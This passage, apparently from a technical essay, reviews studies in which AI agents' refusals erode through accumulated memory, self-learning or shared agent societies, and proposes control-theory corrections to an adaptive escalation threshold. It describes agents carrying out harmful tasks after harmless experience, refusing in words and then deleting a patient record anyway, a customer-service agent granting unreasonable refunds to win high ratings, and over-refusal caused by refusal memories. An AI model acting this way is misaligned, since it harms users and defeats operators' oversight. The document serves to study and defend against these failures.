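|---|---|---|
| 25% → 50% | 5% → 1% | The agent has become more permissive, as if τ had risen to 0.7 |
| 25% → 10% | 5% → 20% | The agent has become stricter, as if τ had fallen to 0.3 |
| 25% → 50% | 5% → 5% | The agent has become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones |

Moving a threshold back would undo the changes in the first two rows but not the change in the last.

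Counting incidents in ordinary use is a poor substitute for fixed test sets. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave an email agent the mailbox of one employee at Enron, a US energy company then approaching collapse. Violations such as leaks of private information accumulated, but they also accumulated for an agent without memory, because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

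In their main experiments, Al-Tawaha and colleagues build the agent's memory from the first 200 interactions, then the first 400, and so on, and give every version the same 40 requests. The answers aren't saved to memory, so the agent can't learn from the test. The same model also answers each request without memory. A violation counts only if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without it is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to something the agent retrieved. They also shuffle the past interactions to find out whether their content or their order matters.

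A company that copies this design needs enough requests to distinguish weakened refusals from chance variation. With 100 harmful requests, a rate near 25% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and halving that error takes 400 requests. Running the first test twice, with no learning in between, shows how many answers vary from run to run.

### Harmless tasks, more harmful compliance

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven language models before and after they gained experience from harmless tasks only. The models' weights never changed. They used two memory frameworks. Agent Workflow Memory extracts reusable procedures from a fixed collection of past tasks and then freezes the memory. ReasoningBank continues to add notes during use, recording what worked and what failed after each task. In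 both, the agent reads the three most relevant entries before it acts.

For the web agents, the harmful tests were the 100 browser tasks of BrowserART and 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench. For agents that plan a household robot's actions in simulation, they were 269 hazardous instructions from SafeAgentBench. The table gives the share of harmful tasks that each agent carried out before and after it received the procedures from Agent Workflow Memory:

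| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% → 53% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62% → 76% | 51.8% → 54.2% | 20.1% → 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% → 73% | 56.2% → 58.1% | 20.4% → 29.0% |
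| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

All 21 rates rose. Some of the increases could be due to chance, such as the six extra tasks out of 100 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BrowserART. But chance is very unlikely to produce 21 increases and no decreases, even though the comparisons aren't fully independent because they share test tasks. The smallest increases, about 2 to 7 percentage points, were on Agent-SafetyBench, which has the most cases.

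Human annotators then examined cases from the ReasoningBank runs in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In most of them, the memory either described a previously harmless action that was dangerous in the new situation, or gave general advice on getting things done. One household agent was asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It retrieved notes about activating key components, moving objects and breaking tasks into steps, explained why each was relevant, and planned to put the burning candle in the cabinet.

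In the remaining cases, the agent had tried the task before learning and failed, rather than refused it, and the memory only helped it put its answer in the right format. These cases made up at most 17% of the flips on BrowserART but between 18% and 39% in the household tests. Lack of skill may also explain why Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, had the lowest household rate at the start. A test should therefore record separately whether the agent refused, tried and failed, or succeeded.

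Tasks also flip in both directions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on BrowserART, the annotators' percentages are consistent with 11 flips from safe to unsafe, but the model's unsafe rate in the ReasoningBank run rose by only 5 points. If the count of 11 is right, about 6 tasks went from unsafe to safe, and the evidence for erosion in this one model is weak.

### Longer prompts or the memories themselves

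Retrieved memories make a prompt longer, and long prompts can impair a language model whatever they contain. To check this, Zhao and colleagues removed the memories and had GPT-4o pad the agent's standing instructions with elaborations of equal length. Averaged over the five models in this comparison, the shares of harmful tasks carried out were:

| | Before learning | With memories | Equally long prompt without memories |
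|---|---|---|---|
| BrowserART | 41.2% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
| SafeAgentBench | 23.3% | 29.9% | 22.7% |

Length therefore explains little or none of the increase. The control is less informative about which property of the memories matters, because the padding was in a different part of the prompt and did not look like the agent's own experience. A stricter control would use notes of the same length and format, in the same place, about something irrelevant to whether to act.

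A household agent based on Qwen3-14B also carried out more harmful tasks when it retrieved seven or nine memories at a time than when it retrieved one or three, although every memory was harmless. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern on web tasks.

In the ReasoningBank runs, harmful compliance rose early and then stayed high, and no model returned to its starting level. In the longest run, Qwen3-32B worked through more than 800 harmless tasks, and its rate of harmful compliance on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. That increase is about 20 of the 657 cases, so the run is better evidence that the agent did not recover than that it kept getting worse, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as continuing decline.

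### When the agent remembers refusing

A deployed agent also receives harmful requests and can remember how it handled them. To simulate this, Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the agents' experience. They controlled whether the resulting memories contained only refusals, only successful executions, or a mixture.

In web tasks with GPT-4o, memories of carrying out harmful tasks made the agent comply with harmful requests increasingly often. Memories of refusals largely prevented this increase, even when the agent also had memories of carrying out harmful tasks. But agents with refusal memories completed fewer harmless tasks, which Zhao and colleagues interpret as over-refusal (refusing requests the agent should accept). Tests of three other models on household tasks showed the same pattern, with agents that had both kinds of memory falling between those that had only one.

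Task success measures over-refusal only indirectly. Since the agent reads just a few entries at a time, a note about a refusal may have displaced one that would have helped with the task. Counting refusals on the harmless set would distinguish this from over-refusal.

When harmful requests are rare, over-refusal can escalate many harmless actions for each miss it prevents. If refusal memories made the example agent behave as if τ were 0.3, each day it would prevent 3 more misses but escalate 155 more harmless actions, which would also tire the reviewers. The effect might be weaker in practice because only 2% of this agent's actions are harmful, so it would have few refusals to remember.

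### Other experiments with memory

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) reported such an effect before Zhao and colleagues did, in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarise its strategies. With those summaries in its prompt, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%, and fulfilled 20.6%, up from 0.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining 25% of cases, so counting only successful attacks would have missed more than half of the lost refusals.

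Telling the agent that the memories were for reference only, and that it had to decide for itself, raised refusals to 66.9%. Shao and colleagues did not control for prompt length, and the result concerns one model, so Zhao's smaller figures are a more reliable guide to the typical size of the effect than the 45-point fall.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues come closest to a replication on newer models, though they measured leaks, not refusals. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 as assistants with access to a developer's files. The files contained unique fake credentials, and the researchers counted a violation whenever one appeared in a reply, a new file or a log. As the memory grew from nothing to 20,000 tokens of routine work, violations increased in all seven combinations of model and software platform. Opus showed the smallest increase. GPT-5.4 reached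 10% on one platform and 30% on the other, a difference of only four of the 20 test tasks.

In their tests of office assistants, violations caused by memory reached 30% to 50% on simulated work for a medical practice and a university when the memory designs searched the whole history. With a short-term memory that favours recent exchanges, the rate stayed roughly flat, often between 10% and 20%. The requests were deliberately difficult, so these rates are weak evidence of how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use. Shuffling the past interactions weakened the effect for some designs but did not remove it, which suggests that the accumulated content matters more than its order.

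Deleting the memory can undo much of the damage. In *MemEvoBench* (2026), attack success dropped substantially when agents answered without their evolved memory. Those memories included misleading material and biased feedback, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of harmless experience. The damage may return if the agent keeps learning in the same way. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found little evidence about what happens when an agent resumes learning after a repair. An operator who removes harmful notes should therefore let the agent learn for a while and then repeat the test.

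### How far the control-theory account applies

In Zhao's main experiments, no task gave the agent a reason to refuse. The agent could therefore get better at harmless tasks without learning anything about when to stop, like a controller whose inputs lack persistent excitation. Its success on those tasks would not reveal weakened refusals, just as the visible error did not reveal the drift in the earlier examples.

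However, these agents retrieve old notes and imitate them, whereas ACI adds up corrections without limit. In the memory experiments, harmful compliance mostly rose early and then levelled off, perhaps because the agent reads only three entries at a time, no matter how many it has saved.

More varied experience did not always help. A controller benefits from varied inputs because the response of the system it controls shows where its estimates are wrong. But when an agent completes a harmful task, its memory records a success, so the agent has no reason to treat the task as a mistake. Harmful tasks in an agent's experience protect it only if something marks them as tasks to refuse.

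None of these experiments reported bursting. The closest case was a simulated customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues followed for 100 rounds, testing it with 10 queries every 10 rounds. The agent behaved safely until round 60, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Its logs recorded that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. The change seems to have come from this one incident rather than a long, unnoticed drift. The evidence is also limited to a single simulation with very few test queries.

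This test design would not show the part of a burst in which a controller corrects itself, because the agent never learns from the test cases.

### Sharp edges in weight space

Refusals may be more likely to fail suddenly when learning changes a model's weights. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2024 finding by Peng and colleagues that safe models occupy a "safety basin". To find the basin, researchers change a model's weights by increasing amounts in random directions and measure how often harmful requests succeed. The success rate stays low for small changes and then jumps at the edge of the basin. Two models could therefore refuse equally well today even though one is much closer to the edge of its basin.

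Bach and colleagues trained two models on 3,000 harmless examples, which they selected by gradient, a measure of how strongly an example pulls on the weights. Examples with large gradients tended to require short answers, which differ from the long ones that the models had learned to give. The basin score in this table is roughly the percentage of attacks that fail, averaged over many random changes to the weights:

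| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B: attack success | Qwen-2.5-7B: basin score | Llama-3.1-8B: attack success | Llama-3.1-8B: basin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 78.5 | 3.2% | 67.7 |
| Moderate gradient | 5.8% | 65.5 | 4.9% | 59.3 |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 57.0 | 9.8% | 52.8 |
| High gradient | 18.4% | 48.8 | 15.1% | 48.9 |

High-gradient examples raised attack success four to seven times as much as the same number of moderate-gradient examples, and lowered the basin score a little over twice as much. Attack success rose as the basin shrank, which is more reassuring for someone who tests a model after each update, because a plain test of refusals would have revealed the problem.

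These measurements do not show that training pushes a model over a sharp edge. Training changes weights in particular directions, so the width of a basin in random directions may be a poor guide to how many more updates are safe. Shao and colleagues tested two models every 10 steps during 200 steps of training on problems the models had made up themselves, and found a gradual decline. But if the edges are as sharp as Peng and colleagues found, a gradual decline in past tests would not reliably predict the next result.

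### Agents that learn only from each other

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a society of agents cannot keep improving itself, remain isolated from human feedback and stay safe all at once. They support this with a mathematical argument, an experiment and observations from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

The mathematics represents the human safety standard as a probability distribution over texts. If each generation of agents learns only from the previous generation's output, the data processing inequality implies that information about that standard cannot increase from one generation to the next. The information could stay constant, so the inequality does not imply that safety declines.

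Wang and colleagues need further assumptions to show a decline. Some safe behaviour must become so rare that the training samples often omit it, and omission must make it rarer still. Suppose that one kind of refusal makes up 1 in 1,000 outputs. A sample of 1,000 outputs then contains no such refusal about 37% of the time, and nothing in that round of training maintains it. This seems plausible for agents that rarely meet harmful requests. However, such agents could avoid the decline without new human feedback by adding a fixed collection of early refusals to every sample. In the theory, a loss of variety among safe answers also counts as a loss of safety, although it need not harm anyone.

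Wang and colleagues ran small groups of agents, all based on Qwen3-8B, through 20 rounds of learning from each other. After each round, the researchers attacked the agents with an automated jailbreak method on 50 harmful requests and rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful). When the agents updated their weights by reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness score rose from 3.6 to 4.1. When they used memory instead, harmfulness rose more slowly, but their accuracy on questions about common misconceptions fell faster. The initial score of 3.6 means that the attack already worked well before any learning, so the experiment only shows further weakening in a defence that was already weak.

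The Moltbook material is a selection of conversations, including one in which agents add details to a plan for destroying human civilisation. Wang and colleagues report no rates and do not compare these agents with how they behaved earlier. The conversations illustrate how agents can encourage each other but are not evidence that the agents became less safe over time.

### Refusals that an agent abandons within a task

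An agent can also abandon a refusal during a single task, before it has stored any experience. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave seven older models access to files and asked them to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Six refused in words, but four of those six, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, then used their tools anyway within the ten turns allowed. One agent called the request unethical and illegal, read the patient database several times, then tried to run code to delete the record.

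This was a pilot with one run per model on this task, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is. Yu and colleagues also counted any use of a tool as a failure, even if the agent only read a file. Still, a test that stopped at the first refusal would have passed six of the seven models, which is a good reason to score what an agent does rather than what it writes.

Yu and colleagues call this behaviour "safety drift", but it differs from the erosion that Zhao and colleagues measured. A new conversation clears the first refusal and everything after it from the agent's context, whereas stored notes affect later conversations. To separate the two, a tester can start every request in a new conversation, let the agent continue until it stops, and compare the results with and without its memory. If the agent also abandons its refusals with an empty memory, deleting its notes will not solve the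 problem.

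## Correcting the update rule

Even when people report every miss, the ACI rule can raise τ to 10.5 in a quiet period, because it adds up unused misses without limit. Control engineers call this wind-up and know it from much simpler devices. If a heating controller adds up its past errors while the heater is already at full power, the stored sum keeps the heat on long after the room is warm. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe an adaptive controller as a nonlinear version of the same mechanism, in which a bounded disturbance can wind a parameter up to infinity. The standard remedies subtract a correction h from each update:

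τ(t+1) = τ(t) + η(α − m(t)) − h(t)

Adding up the changes over T actions, as in the proof of the ACI bound, gives

M/T = α + (τ(1) − τ(T+1) − H) / (ηT)

where H is the sum of all the corrections. If H is positive, the corrections have made τ stricter overall, and the bound on misses survives as long as τ still cannot fall more than one step below zero. If H is negative, the agent can exceed the bound by up to |H|/η misses. The sign of H therefore shows which corrections are safe to add.

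The examples below use the same settings as the quiet-period example, α = 0.01 and η = 0.01. Ordinary traffic has 20 harmful actions among 1,000 a day, and the target of 10 misses puts τ at 0.7.

### Leakage

Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotovic introduced leakage, also called σ-modification, in the early 1980s. It pulls a learned parameter towards a reference value, which was zero in the original version. For the agent, the natural reference is the 0.5 that the developers chose:

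h(t) = ησ(τ(t) − 0.5)

The constant σ sets the strength of the pull. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019) points out that the pull has the same formula as L2 regularization, which machine-learning engineers use to keep a model's weights small.

With σ = 0.1, τ rises during a quiet period only until the pull cancels the upward push. This happens when 0.1 × (τ − 0.5) = 0.01, so τ levels off at 0.6 however long the quiet period lasts. Control theory has a similar guarantee. For example, *Robust PIDNet Control of a Dual-Actuator Thrust Vectoring Platform* (2026) proves that its controller's learned weights stay bounded for any positive amount of leakage.

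The pull also acts when τ has a good reason to be far from 0.5. To stay at 0.3, τ needs a miss rate of 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 3%, which is three times the target. A weaker pull costs less but permits more drift:

| Leakage σ | Highest τ in a quiet period | Miss rate at which τ stays at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1% |
| 0.02 | 1.0 | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 3% |

If harmful actions rise to 100 a day, the agent needs a threshold of 0.3 to keep misses at 10 a day. With σ = 0.1, τ settles at about 0.41 instead, and the agent misses about 19 a day.

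*Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) shows where this cost comes from. For a simple plant with leakage, it derives

dV/dt ≤ −min(c, σ)V + σθ²/(2Γ) + d²/(2c)

Here V combines the output error with the parameter error, c is the damping that the controller supplies, Γ is the adaptation gain, d is the disturbance and θ is the correct parameter. The first term makes V shrink exponentially, which is the main reason to use leakage. The middle term remains even without a disturbance, and its size depends on θ, which the designer doesn't know. As a result, the estimate is no longer a reliable measurement of the parameter. For the agent, θ corresponds to the distance between 0.5 and the right threshold.

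Leakage can even cause bursts, as it did when the gain decayed in the controller that Sane, Bernstein and Sussman studied. The agent has a milder version of this problem. Suppose an attack drives τ down to 0.3 and then pauses for a day. Plain ACI would raise τ to 0.4, but with σ = 0.1, τ rises to 0.49, so the agent is more permissive when the attack resumes.

A designer can avoid both problems by applying the pull only when τ is above 0.5. H is then never negative, so the bound on misses still holds, and τ can stay at 0.3 without any penalty. The limit of 0.6 in quiet periods is unchanged. The remaining drawback is that τ settles at 0.54 instead of 0.7 in ordinary traffic, so the agent escalates about 52 actions a day instead of 20, though it misses 6 harmful actions instead of 10.

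### E-modification

Kumpati Narendra and Anuradha Annaswamy proposed e-modification in 1987 to reduce the cost of leakage. As *Scalability Concept for Predictable Closed-Loop Response of Adaptive Controllers* (2014) explains, it replaces the constant strength of the pull with one proportional to the size of the error:

h = ησ|e|(τ − 0.5)

When the error e disappears, the pull also disappears, so the parameter can keep the value learned from the data. In flight-control simulations, *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* found smaller errors with e-modification than with leakage or a dead zone.

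For the agent, e is the target α minus the recent miss rate. The error scales both the ordinary update and the pull, so its size doesn't affect where they balance. τ stops rising at 0.5 + 1/σ and stops falling at 0.5 − 1/σ. Setting σ to 0.1, which worked for leakage, would let τ rise to 10.5. With σ = 10, a quiet period raises τ only to 0.6, but τ can no longer fall below 0.4. If τ starts below 0.4, excess misses push it up, because the pull is stronger than the correction.

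Setting σ = 2 is a compromise that keeps τ roughly between 0 and 1. The miss rate needed to hold τ at 0.3 then depends on how the software measures the error. It is about 1.1% if the software updates τ once a day from that day's miss rate, slightly better than the 1.4% for leakage with the same upper limit, and 2.3% if it updates τ after every action. A single action is either a miss or not, so its error is never zero and the pull never disappears. E-modification suits a continuously measured error, such as an aircraft's deviation from its intended pitch, much better than a rare yes-or-no event.

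### Dead zones

A dead zone switches adaptation off while the error is small enough to be noise. Vladimir Yakubovich used dead zones in learning algorithms in the 1960s, and Peterson and Narendra analysed one for adaptive control in 1982. If r is the share of misses among the last 100 actions, a version for the agent updates τ once per 100 actions:

change in τ = 100η(α − r) if |α − r| > d, and 0 otherwise

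Engineers choose a width d slightly above the largest disturbance they expect. Tsakalis states that if the plant doesn't change and d is large enough, the error is guaranteed to eventually stay within the zone. *Contraction Metrics in Adaptive Nonlinear Control* (2019) proves a similar result for a class of nonlinear controllers.

For the agent, the disturbance is mostly chance variation in the miss rate. Over 100 actions, a miss rate of 1% has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so a reasonable width is 2 points. A record with no misses is only 1 point below the target, so it never loosens the threshold, and τ is still 0.5 after 100 quiet days.

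No other result can raise τ either, because the miss rate cannot go below zero. But four or more misses in 100 actions lower τ by at least 0.03. At a true miss rate of 1%, this happens by chance every five or six days. These drops become rarer as τ falls, and at 5 misses a day they occur about once every two months. An agent with this rule gradually becomes stricter until a person raises τ by hand.

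The drift returns with a longer record. Over a full day of 1,000 actions, the standard error is about 0.3 points, so the same reasoning gives a width of 0.6. A day without misses then falls outside the zone, and τ rises by 0.1 a day, as it does without the correction. The zone prevents drift in quiet periods only if it is at least as wide as the target α, even when the standard error gives a smaller width.

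The formula also tolerates a miss rate of up to 3%. This is a limited problem, because when the true rate is high but still within the zone, the observed rate often exceeds 3% by chance. At a true rate of 2%, about one in seven blocks of 100 actions contains at least four misses, which lowers τ.

In Tsakalis's simulation, where the disturbance never exceeded 0.5, a dead zone of 0.6 made the bursts much smaller, but the controller no longer corrected moderate errors, so its average error increased. Tsakalis also proved that a dead zone cannot guarantee a small peak error when the plant changes, for example when the vendor replaces the scoring model during a quiet month.

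### Projection

Projection clips a learned parameter to keep it inside a set fixed in advance. *Modular Lie Algebraic PDE Control of Multibody Flexible Manipulators* (2026) gives a scalar version that suits τ. When the parameter has reached a limit, the rule cancels any update that would push it further out and accepts all others. If the correct value lies inside the permitted range, every cancelled update would have moved the parameter away from it, so the usual stability proof still holds.

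A cap on τ greatly reduces the damage from a long quiet period. Each miss lowers τ by 0.0099, so the number of consecutive misses needed to bring it back to 0.5 is:

| Cap on τ | τ after 100 quiet days | Misses needed to return to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | About 1,011 |
| 1 | 1.0 | About 51 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | About 11 |

The cap of 0.6 also applies in ordinary traffic, where the target alone would put τ at 0.7. With the cap, the agent escalates 40 actions a day instead of 20 and misses 7.5 instead of 10. If a miss is more than about seven times as bad as a needless escalation, the cap is worth having even without quiet periods.

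*Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems* (2011) describes a method for several parameters that removes only the part of an update that points out of the permitted set, and does so gradually near the boundary, so the other parameters can keep adjusting. This helps with the rule that gave new users the threshold a and experienced users a + b, where data from experienced users alone raised a to 0.6. If the developers cap a at 0.5, b rises to 0.2 instead. Experienced users still get 0.7, and new users keep the threshold that the developers chose.

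Projection doesn't prevent drift within the permitted range, so the range has to be narrow. Tsakalis tested a way to narrow it automatically. One estimator updates the controller's parameters but is restricted to values that a second estimator finds consistent with the data and a known limit on the noise. In the simulation, this reduced later bursts almost as well as a dead zone did, without the dead zone's increase in average error. The first burst was as large as with a fixed range, because no informative data had arrived yet.

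This method is risky for a safety threshold because it excludes values permanently, which relies on the plant staying the same. After the vendor replaces the scoring model, the old data may exclude the new correct threshold, and the designer would have to restart the second estimator from the full range.

### A limit on strictness can break the bound

A cap on τ cancels only upward movement, so it makes H positive and preserves the bound on misses. A floor, which limits how strict τ can become, makes H negative whenever it cancels downward movement.

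Suppose the company sets a floor of 0.5 to protect its reviewers from extra work. Harmful actions then triple to 60 a day, while the total stays at 1,000. Meeting the target of 10 misses a day now requires a threshold of about 0.39, but the floor keeps τ at 0.5, where the agent misses 15 a day. The rule cancels 0.05 of downward movement every day. τ stays at 0.5 throughout, so it doesn't reveal the excess misses, but after 100 days H is −5, which corresponds to 500 misses above the target.

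Even a floor of exactly zero can break the bound, although the agent escalates every action at τ = 0. Suppose an attacker can produce harmful actions with scores very close to zero. At τ = 0 the agent escalates the next action, and τ rises to 0.0001. The attacker's next action scores lower than that and goes through. The miss should lower τ to −0.0098, but the floor resets it to 0. This cycle repeats, so half of all actions are misses. Without the floor, the agent would escalate about 98 more actions before τ rose above zero again, and the miss rate would be close to 1%.

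*Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (Gollapudi, Kollias et al., 2026) analyses this problem in general. It studies systems that must choose a low-cost set of options while including at least one success at a target rate. For instance, a ride-sharing company might ask only a few drivers whether they are available. The paper's rule uses an ACI update to adjust λ, which sets the weight of success relative to cost. λ rises after a failure and falls after a success.

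Many algorithms of this type clip λ to a fixed range. Gollapudi and colleagues show that the updates that clipping cancels can add up to a constant error per round, because clipping discards failures for which the algorithm has not yet compensated. They leave λ unclipped and change the decision when λ reaches a limit. At the upper limit, the system takes an action that is certain to succeed, such as choosing every option, and at zero it chooses nothing. The real successes and failures that follow bring λ back into range.

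They compared the two approaches in a simulated outage, with a target success rate of 50%, a step size of 0.05 and an upper limit of 2 on λ. The system could choose a safe option at a cost of 1, a cheap option at a cost of 0.05, or a free option that always failed. Over 2,000 rounds, the cheap option always worked except between rounds 800 and 1,300, when it always failed. In the clipped version, λ rose to 2 and stayed there. The system kept choosing the cheap option because that option's long record still looked good, and the system never made up for the failures. The version with boundary actions switched to the safe option whenever λ reached 2. This version is guaranteed to fall at most 42 successes short of the target in any stretch of rounds, so it had at least 208 successes during the 500-round outage.

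The result was similar in a test with real images, where the system had to return a set of labels that contained the right one 80% of the time. The researchers first used images for which the classifier ranked the right label among its top five, then switched to images for which it ranked that label 80th or lower. After the switch, the clipped version kept returning short lists for much longer than the unclipped one. In another test, clipping made the system cheaper, but only because the system missed its target success rate.

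The agent's boundary action is to escalate everything, and the plain ACI rule already does this when τ is zero or less. On the permissive side, a safety threshold's update rule should discard unused failures, so the agent should not copy the method of Gollapudi and colleagues. They want the success rate to match the target in both directions, which requires their rule to keep track of unused failures as well as excess ones.

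A designer should therefore cap the stored value of τ, not just the value the agent applies. If the software stores 10.5 but applies 0.6, the agent stays at 0.6 for about 1,000 misses before it becomes stricter. On the strict side, a floor at −η is safe. If escalating everything prevents all misses, τ never falls that low, so the floor changes nothing. If reviewers let harmful actions through, the floor stops τ from falling without limit, and the agent can leave full escalation after about 100 actions without a miss.

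### Smaller and slower steps

The simplest change is to lower the adaptation gain η. This makes τ less sensitive to chance and reduces the swings caused by delayed reports, but it does not prevent drift. The lag that Kokotovic and colleagues analysed causes drift at any gain, and Tsakalis cites two studies in which ordinary gradient rules with small gains still produced bursts.

In the quiet-period example, if η is reduced from 0.01 to 0.001, τ rises to 1.5 instead of 10.5. But each miss then lowers τ by only a tenth as much, so returning to 0.5 still takes about 1,010 misses. The smaller gain also weakens the ACI bound, which permits 501 misses above the target instead of 51.

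A limit on daily changes in τ is more useful, because it can be different for increases and decreases. Anderson's 2005 survey argued for "safe" controller changes. Data collected with one controller can show whether a similar one would be stable but may be misleading about a very different one, so each new controller should stay close to the last.

Suppose τ may change by at most 0.01 a day in either direction. After 100 quiet days, it is 1.5. When ordinary traffic returns, τ takes 50 days to fall to 1. The agent misses all 20 harmful actions each day during that time, or 1,000 in total. If the limit applies only to increases, τ falls by 0.1 a day and reaches 1 after 5 days and 100 misses. Limiting increases also keeps H positive, so the ACI bound holds, whereas limiting decreases can break the bound for the same reason a floor can.

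The one-sided limit has a small drawback in ordinary traffic. Daily misses vary by chance, and the limit reduces the threshold's increases after good days but not its decreases after bad ones. The rule therefore balances at about 8.6 misses a day instead of 10, with τ near 0.64. The benefit is that the threshold needs at least 50 days to rise from 0.5 to 1, which gives people time to notice the rise.

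Annaswamy and Fradkov describe a related technique for machines whose commands have limits on size and speed. The controller calculates how much of each command the limit removed and accounts for that amount when learning, so that it does not mistake the limit's effect for a property of the system it controls. A designer can do something similar by logging every h(t). If a cap keeps τ at 0.6 for months, τ looks stable, but a steadily growing H shows that the rule would have loosened it a long way without the cap.

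These formulas are harder to apply when the threshold is part of a model's weights, because nobody knows which values to cap. One option is to limit the total amount of learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that continued self-improvement can make a system harder to correct while its performance stays the same. To illustrate this, they trained a small classifier on artificial data. The capped version stopped once its updates added up to 2.40, while the uncapped version continued to 5.76. They then gave both the same corrective training:

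| Measure | Capped | Uncapped |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.917 ± 0.004 | 0.915 ± 0.005 |
| Test loss minus training loss | 0.030 ± 0.034 | 0.058 ± 0.037 |
| Improvement after correction | 0.0050 ± 0.0039 | 0.0044 ± 0.0033 |
| Improvement per unit of change in the weights | 0.080 ± 0.052 | 0.061 ± 0.039 |

The averages favour the cap, but the difference in improvement after correction is 0.0006, several times smaller than the uncertainty in either number. If the two versions shared random starting points, comparing them pair by pair might give a clearer result, but the published figures don't include that comparison. Wang, Dorchen and Jin call the experiment a toy. It is at most weak evidence that a cap on learning preserves the ability to correct a model, and it did not measure refusals.

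### Matching corrections to faults

For a threshold like the example agent's, a cap on the stored τ and a limit on daily increases are a sensible starting point. Both are easy to explain, and neither weakens the bound on misses. The other corrections are useful for particular faults:

| Fault | Correction | Setting for the example agent | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ rises while no harmful actions arrive | Cap on the stored τ | 0.6 | 20 more escalations a day in ordinary traffic |
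| The same, but the designer wants no hard limit | Leakage that acts only above 0.5 | σ = 0.1 | 32 more escalations a day in ordinary traffic |
| A short run of wrong feedback loosens τ | Limit on daily increases | 0.01 a day | τ is slow to loosen when it should |
| τ reacts to chance | Smaller gain | η = 0.001 | Slower response to real changes, and the same number of unused misses after a quiet period |
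| Clean records loosen τ although they prove little | Dead zone at least as wide as α | 2 points over 100 actions | A person has to loosen τ by hand |
| Delayed reports make τ swing | Smaller gain | Depends on the delay | Slower response to real changes |
| Data from one group of users loosen another group's threshold | Cap on the parameter that the data do not determine | a at most 0.5 | New users may get needless escalations |
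| τ falls without limit because reviewers let harmful actions through | Floor one step below zero | −0.01 | Harmful actions that reviewers approve still go ahead |
| The scoring model changes during a quiet period | None | – | τ stays wrong until new labels arrive |
| Nobody reports the misses | None | – | A cap limits the damage but does not supply the missing labels |

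## Adding audits and pausing adaptation

None of the corrections to the update rule helped when nobody reported the misses or when the scoring model changed during a quiet period, because the rule had too little data in both cases. For a controller with this problem, Anderson's 2005 survey suggests either adding a small, varied signal to the input to make the data informative, or switching adaptation off until the data are informative.

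For a safety threshold, the added signal can come from random audits, which obtain a case's true label regardless of what the threshold decided, or from seeded test cases, which the company wrote and so knows the right answers to. Switching adaptation off means freezing τ at its current value. Audits and seeded cases take up people's time and a freeze takes almost none, so it makes sense to design the freeze first.

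### A rule for freezing the threshold

A freeze needs a test of whether recent data carry enough information. One option uses a windowed version of the information matrix from the logs check:

S = Σ φᵢφᵢᵀ

The sum runs over every action in the last W days that someone has labelled harmful, and φᵢ is the regressor for action i. The agent may raise τ only while the smallest eigenvalue of S is at least k, but may lower it at any time. Like a cap, the freeze blocks only increases in τ, so it preserves the bound on misses.

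The sum leaves out harmless actions because they can mask a lack of information about misses. *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) shows that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, the usual excitation matrix equals, up to a scale factor, the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely data determine the parameters. This equality doesn't carry over to misses, which are rare yes-or-no events. In a quiet month, ordinary traffic varies as much as ever, so a matrix built from all actions would indicate enough excitation even though the data contain almost no information about misses.

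With a single threshold, φ is always 1 and S is the number of labelled harmful actions in the window. The earlier rule of thumb gives k = 25. In the quiet-period example, there are 20 harmful actions a day before the quiet period, all labelled, and τ rises from 0.5 by 0.1 a day. A three-day window starts with 60 harmful actions and falls below 25 after 1.75 days, so τ stops at about 0.68 instead of 10.5. With a ten-day window, τ would reach 1.38. If the company also limits increases to 0.01 a day, the ten-day window is safe too, because τ reaches only 0.59.

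The eigenvalue matters when there are several parameters. Consider the earlier rule, with thresholds a for new users and a + b for experienced ones, when 1% of actions come from new users. A 30-day window then contains about 600 harmful actions, 6 of them from new users, and the eigenvalues of S are about 1,191 and 3. The smaller eigenvalue is roughly half the number of cases from new users, so 25 cases correspond to k = 12.5. Because 3 is below 12.5, the rule freezes both parameters.

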